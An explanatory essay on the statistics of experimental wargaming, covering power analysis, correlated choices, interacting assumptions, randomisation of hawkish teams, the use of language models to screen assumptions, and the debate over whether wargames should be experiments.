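Before recruiting anyone, organisers can calculate the smallest difference their experiment would reliably detect. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) recommends this calculation, called a power analysis, for estimating how many games to run. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, or "power", of detecting one that does. To meet both conditions, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second).

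Suppose 48 teams, the number in the Stanford game, are split evenly into two groups, and half the teams in one group order an attack. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' shares is at most √(0.25/24 + 0.25/24), or 14.4 percentage points, so the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 40 points. A more exact formula gives 37, because answers vary less when a share is further from 50%. The share of teams ordering an attack in the other group would therefore have to be at least about 87% or at most about 13%.

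The CSIS games involved 29 people. For that number, the rough formula gives 52 percentage points, which is impossible starting from 50%. The more exact formula gives about 45 points, a rise from 50% to 95%. Even that figure holds only if the 29 people decided independently, but each CSIS group talked in a shared room.

| Sample, split evenly | Smallest difference reliably detected, from a 50% baseline |
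|---|---|
| 29 individuals | 45 points |
| 48 teams | 37 points |
| 100 teams | 27 points |
| 200 teams | 19 points |
| 400 teams | 14 points |
| 775 teams | 10 points |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many teams. With five players each, the 775 teams in the last row would need almost 3,900 people.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

If an assumption really changed the share of attacks by 20 points, an experiment with 48 teams would fail to detect the change about seven times out of ten. Suppose 12 of 24 teams choose auto-fire when they read a high accuracy figure, and 10 of 24 do when they read a low one. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −20 to +36. An analyst would be correct to report no significant effect, but the higher figure might still make teams much more willing to use auto-fire, somewhat less willing, or neither.

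To support a claim of no effect, organisers have to say in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 10 points, SIGNAL just passes, with an interval from about −8 to +9, but it fails without the last round, when the interval runs from −4 to +14. A 48-team experiment cannot pass, because even if the two groups gave identical results, it would take about 385 teams to narrow the interval to 10 points either way.

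The interval covers only chance variation within one game and one pool of players. Reddie and Goldblum also presented similar situations in a survey, where the additional weapons increased nuclear use by a statistically significant amount, a result the games did not clearly reproduce.

### Several choices by one player

Counting every choice as an independent observation can make a small experiment look larger than it is. A player who favours force will probably favour it each time, so the second choice adds less information than the first. If each player makes *m* choices and the correlation between them is *r*, the effective number of observations is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With three choices per player and a correlation of 0.5, the roughly 78 first-round choices in the CSIS games would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones.

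Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use in the SIGNAL results first by game (425 observations) and then by nuclear-armed player (850). The estimated effect is the same to three decimal places, and so is the overall rate of nuclear use, but the standard error of the effect falls from 0.218 to 0.154, as it would if someone had entered every game twice. Either both players used nuclear weapons in every game in which one did, or Reddie and Goldblum assigned each game's outcome to both players. In either case the second player adds no information, so the larger standard error is the right one.

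When a team makes one decision, it counts as one observation. The 214 people in the Stanford game therefore provide 48 observations, one per team, on any question the teams decided jointly.

### Assumptions that matter only together

Changing one assumption at a time can miss a danger that arises only from a combination. In this invented version of the cable-ship game, the boats raise false alarms in either 1% or 15% of harmless approaches, and the table gives the share of games in which Blue orders a further attack:

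| False-alarm rate | Human in the loop | Auto-fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 15% | 20% | 60% |

Reliability makes a difference of 40 points when the system fires automatically, but none when a human is in the loop, because an officer stops the false alarms.

Suppose the organisers start with reliable boats and a human in the loop. They make the boats less reliable and see no change. They restore the reliable boats, switch them to auto-fire, and again see no change. They might well report that neither assumption matters, even though they never tested unreliable boats on auto-fire, the one dangerous combination. Averaging over the whole table is also misleading, because it gives reliability an effect of 20 points, which is wrong both with a human in the loop and on auto-fire.

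The organisers would need about 36 teams in each cell, or 144 in total, to detect this interaction with 80% power. The same difficulty arises whenever someone tests whether the effect of autonomy survives a change in another assumption, because the test estimates a difference between two differences. Its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison with the same number of teams.

Schneider and colleagues ran a real experiment of this type with 115 teams. In their more violent scenario, these shares of teams used nuclear weapons:

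| | Own system secure | Own system vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Can break into the enemy's system | 21% | 11% |
| Cannot | 0% | 0% |

The ability to break in clearly matters. About nine teams used nuclear weapons and all of them had this ability, which would happen by chance in roughly one of 500 experiments. The vulnerability may have restrained some of these teams, but the gap between 21% and 11% has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

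Five assumptions, such as reliability, human control, the starting point, the opponent and the players' goals, produce 32 combinations if each has two values. Comparing any two combinations as precisely as the 48-team experiment compares its groups would take 24 teams per combination, or 768 teams and 3,840 players in total.

Organisers need far fewer teams if they only want the average effect of each assumption. They can run 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that every value of each assumption appears equally often with every value of the others. With three teams per combination, this takes 48 teams, and each of the five assumptions can still be tested by comparing 24 teams with 24 others. The Stanford game used a simpler form of this design, with all eight combinations of its three treatments.

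In this design, an interaction between two assumptions would have to reach about 80 points to be reliably detectable, and the analysis assumes that no three assumptions interact. With five tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has any effect. Such an experiment is probably best used to find one or two large effects, with the next set of teams used to test a pair of assumptions suspected of interacting.

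### Hawkish and cautious teams

Some teams will order an attack under almost any assumptions. That may be why 94% of the Stanford teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second, compared with 65% of those that de-escalated first. If one group has more of these hawkish teams, the organisers may mistake the teams' temperament for an effect of the treatment.

Random assignment prevents this on average but not in every experiment. Suppose 24 of 48 teams are hawkish. In about 15% of random splits into equal groups, one group gets at least 15 of the hawkish teams. If the split is 15 to 9, the Stanford percentages imply that 83% of the first group and 76% of the second would be aggressive in the second move, even if the treatment did nothing. That 7-point gap could hide a modest real effect or make it look twice as large. Without random assignment, the problem could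 be much worse. Organisers who gave one briefing to military officers and the other to diplomats might create a gap of up to 29 points.

Analysts can reduce the risk that one group gets more hawkish teams by chance. They can measure players' attitudes to force in a questionnaire, pair similar teams and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the treatment. If teams play on different days and pairing is impractical, analysts can compare teams with similar attitudes afterwards. The gain in precision is modest, equivalent on the Stanford figures to adding about seven teams to an experiment with 48.

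The questionnaire has to come before the treatment. In a study of China's posture, a team's first-move orders are a fair measure of its temperament, because players learned about the posture later. The orders can't be used this way to study the accuracy figure, because players had already read it and it may have influenced them.

### Using language models to choose what to test

Because human teams are scarce, organisers could have language models play first. Running each of 32 combinations of assumptions 30 times would take 960 games, and League and Dawson expect models to complete hundreds of games in hours. Organisers could then see which assumptions change the models' decisions most and reserve the human teams for testing those.

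Keay and Peters (2026) had GPT-5.1 simulate a war over Taiwan, playing both sides. Their nuclear strategy paper, *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. They ran a baseline and three variations 100 times each. Within every version, they randomly varied other assumptions, such as alliance cohesion and leaders' appetite for risk. This is sensible because a result that appears only with one set of allies would be diluted.

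When the United States had more nuclear weapons for regional use, including bombs on forward-deployed aircraft and intermediate-range missiles, China's share of victories fell from 32% to 19%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that fall is about 1 to 25 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Keay and Peters also write that the larger arsenal deterred Chinese nuclear use, which fell from around 15% of runs to 10%. The interval for that change runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4, so chance could explain it. They also report a nuclear exchange in 13.7% of runs, which is impossible with exactly 100 runs.

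More runs would narrow these intervals but would not make the model behave more like a government. League and Dawson point out that repeating a biased measurement does not remove the bias. Suppose human teams would order an attack in 30% of games and a model does so in 60%. After 100 runs, the model's interval is about 50% to 70%. After 10,000 runs, it is 59% to 61%, and the estimate is still 30 points above the human rate.

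The instructions are one possible source of bias in the Heritage simulation. They included an analytical framework and material from an earlier exercise with 15 people, and a model given a framework may well produce wars that fit it. Keay and Peters then sorted the results into that framework's categories, including the "optimal instability" of the title.

For screening, a constant bias would do little harm. If a model were 30 points too aggressive in every version of a game, the differences between versions would still be right. A model that reacts to the wrong assumptions is a bigger problem, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues tested three treatments on three models, and in eight of the nine cases the model agreed with the human teams on whether there was a detectable effect. In the ninth, GPT-3.5 differed from the human teams by responding to the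 crew's training. But agreement on "no effect" is weak evidence because the human sample could reveal only large effects. The models also differed from people on many individual choices. GPT-3.5 matched the human frequencies on 16 of 21 possible actions, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched on 10 and 9.

The way researchers run a model is also an assumption. Lamparth and colleagues found that the models generally chose more aggressive actions when they first had to write out a discussion between the players. An organiser who screens assumptions with a single prompt could therefore discard one that would have changed the results under a different prompt.

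Models are still useful for deciding which assumptions to test first, particularly if the same assumption affects several models from different developers. But a lack of effect in models is a poor reason to drop an assumption. Temperament made no detectable difference to the Stanford models, so screening with them would have discarded it, though it seems to matter a good deal among people. League and Dawson recommend calibrating models against an outside reference, such as human play, historical crises or problems with a known mathematical solution. They also recommend keeping the model version fixed, because the effect of a developer's update halfway through a study could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

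### Whether wargames should be experiments at all

Some experienced wargamers think this is the wrong thing to expect of a game. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College argue that people who seek quantitative rigour misunderstand what wargames can produce. They think a game's value is in what commanders do and say when a plan fails, and they compare the demand for data to "criticizing a historian for not using regression analysis". War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* says more bluntly that anyone who wants a number should use another method.

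They mainly criticize the use of software to adjudicate games. Players can argue with an umpire who rules that a missile sank a carrier, but they tend to accept the same ruling from a computer, even if it rests on guesses about weapons that nobody has used. The warning also applies to experiments, where a percentage from 48 teams can look like a forecast even though it only describes how those teams handled one invented crisis.

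Advocates of experimental wargaming reply that it supplements traditional games rather than replacing them. Letchford and colleagues say that their game, SIGNAL, lacks the realism of a tactical game and the contact with policymakers of a seminar. Rautenbach argues that simpler rules let researchers trace cause and effect without stifling players, since chess has strict rules and still leaves room for creativity. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) blame "guild-like" communities of wargamers for resisting advances in social science.

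The critics are right that a game run once to find out what might go wrong doesn't need a control group, which would waste money and probably make the game duller. But people also draw causal conclusions from such games, as RAND did about the speed of autonomous systems. Those conclusions need a comparison, whatever the exercise is called, because a discussion among players can't establish them, however vivid it is.

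In *Rolling the Iron Dice*, Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019) propose a more practical approach, a cycle in which wargames, technical analysis, military exercises and experiments inform one another. They object to judging every method by the standards of economics and physics. They were responding to an article by Compton, who had described a similar Pentagon project that used models to confirm or refute a game's assumptions between rounds of play. For autonomous boats, engineers could measure the false-alarm rate at sea, an exploratory game could show how crews and cabinets react to it, and an experiment could test the most worrying reaction.

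The exploratory game has to come early in that cycle, because organisers can vary only the assumptions they have noticed. Even an early game can miss an important assumption. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Many people had played that war in many different ways, but none had questioned the assumption that pilots would want to survive their missions.
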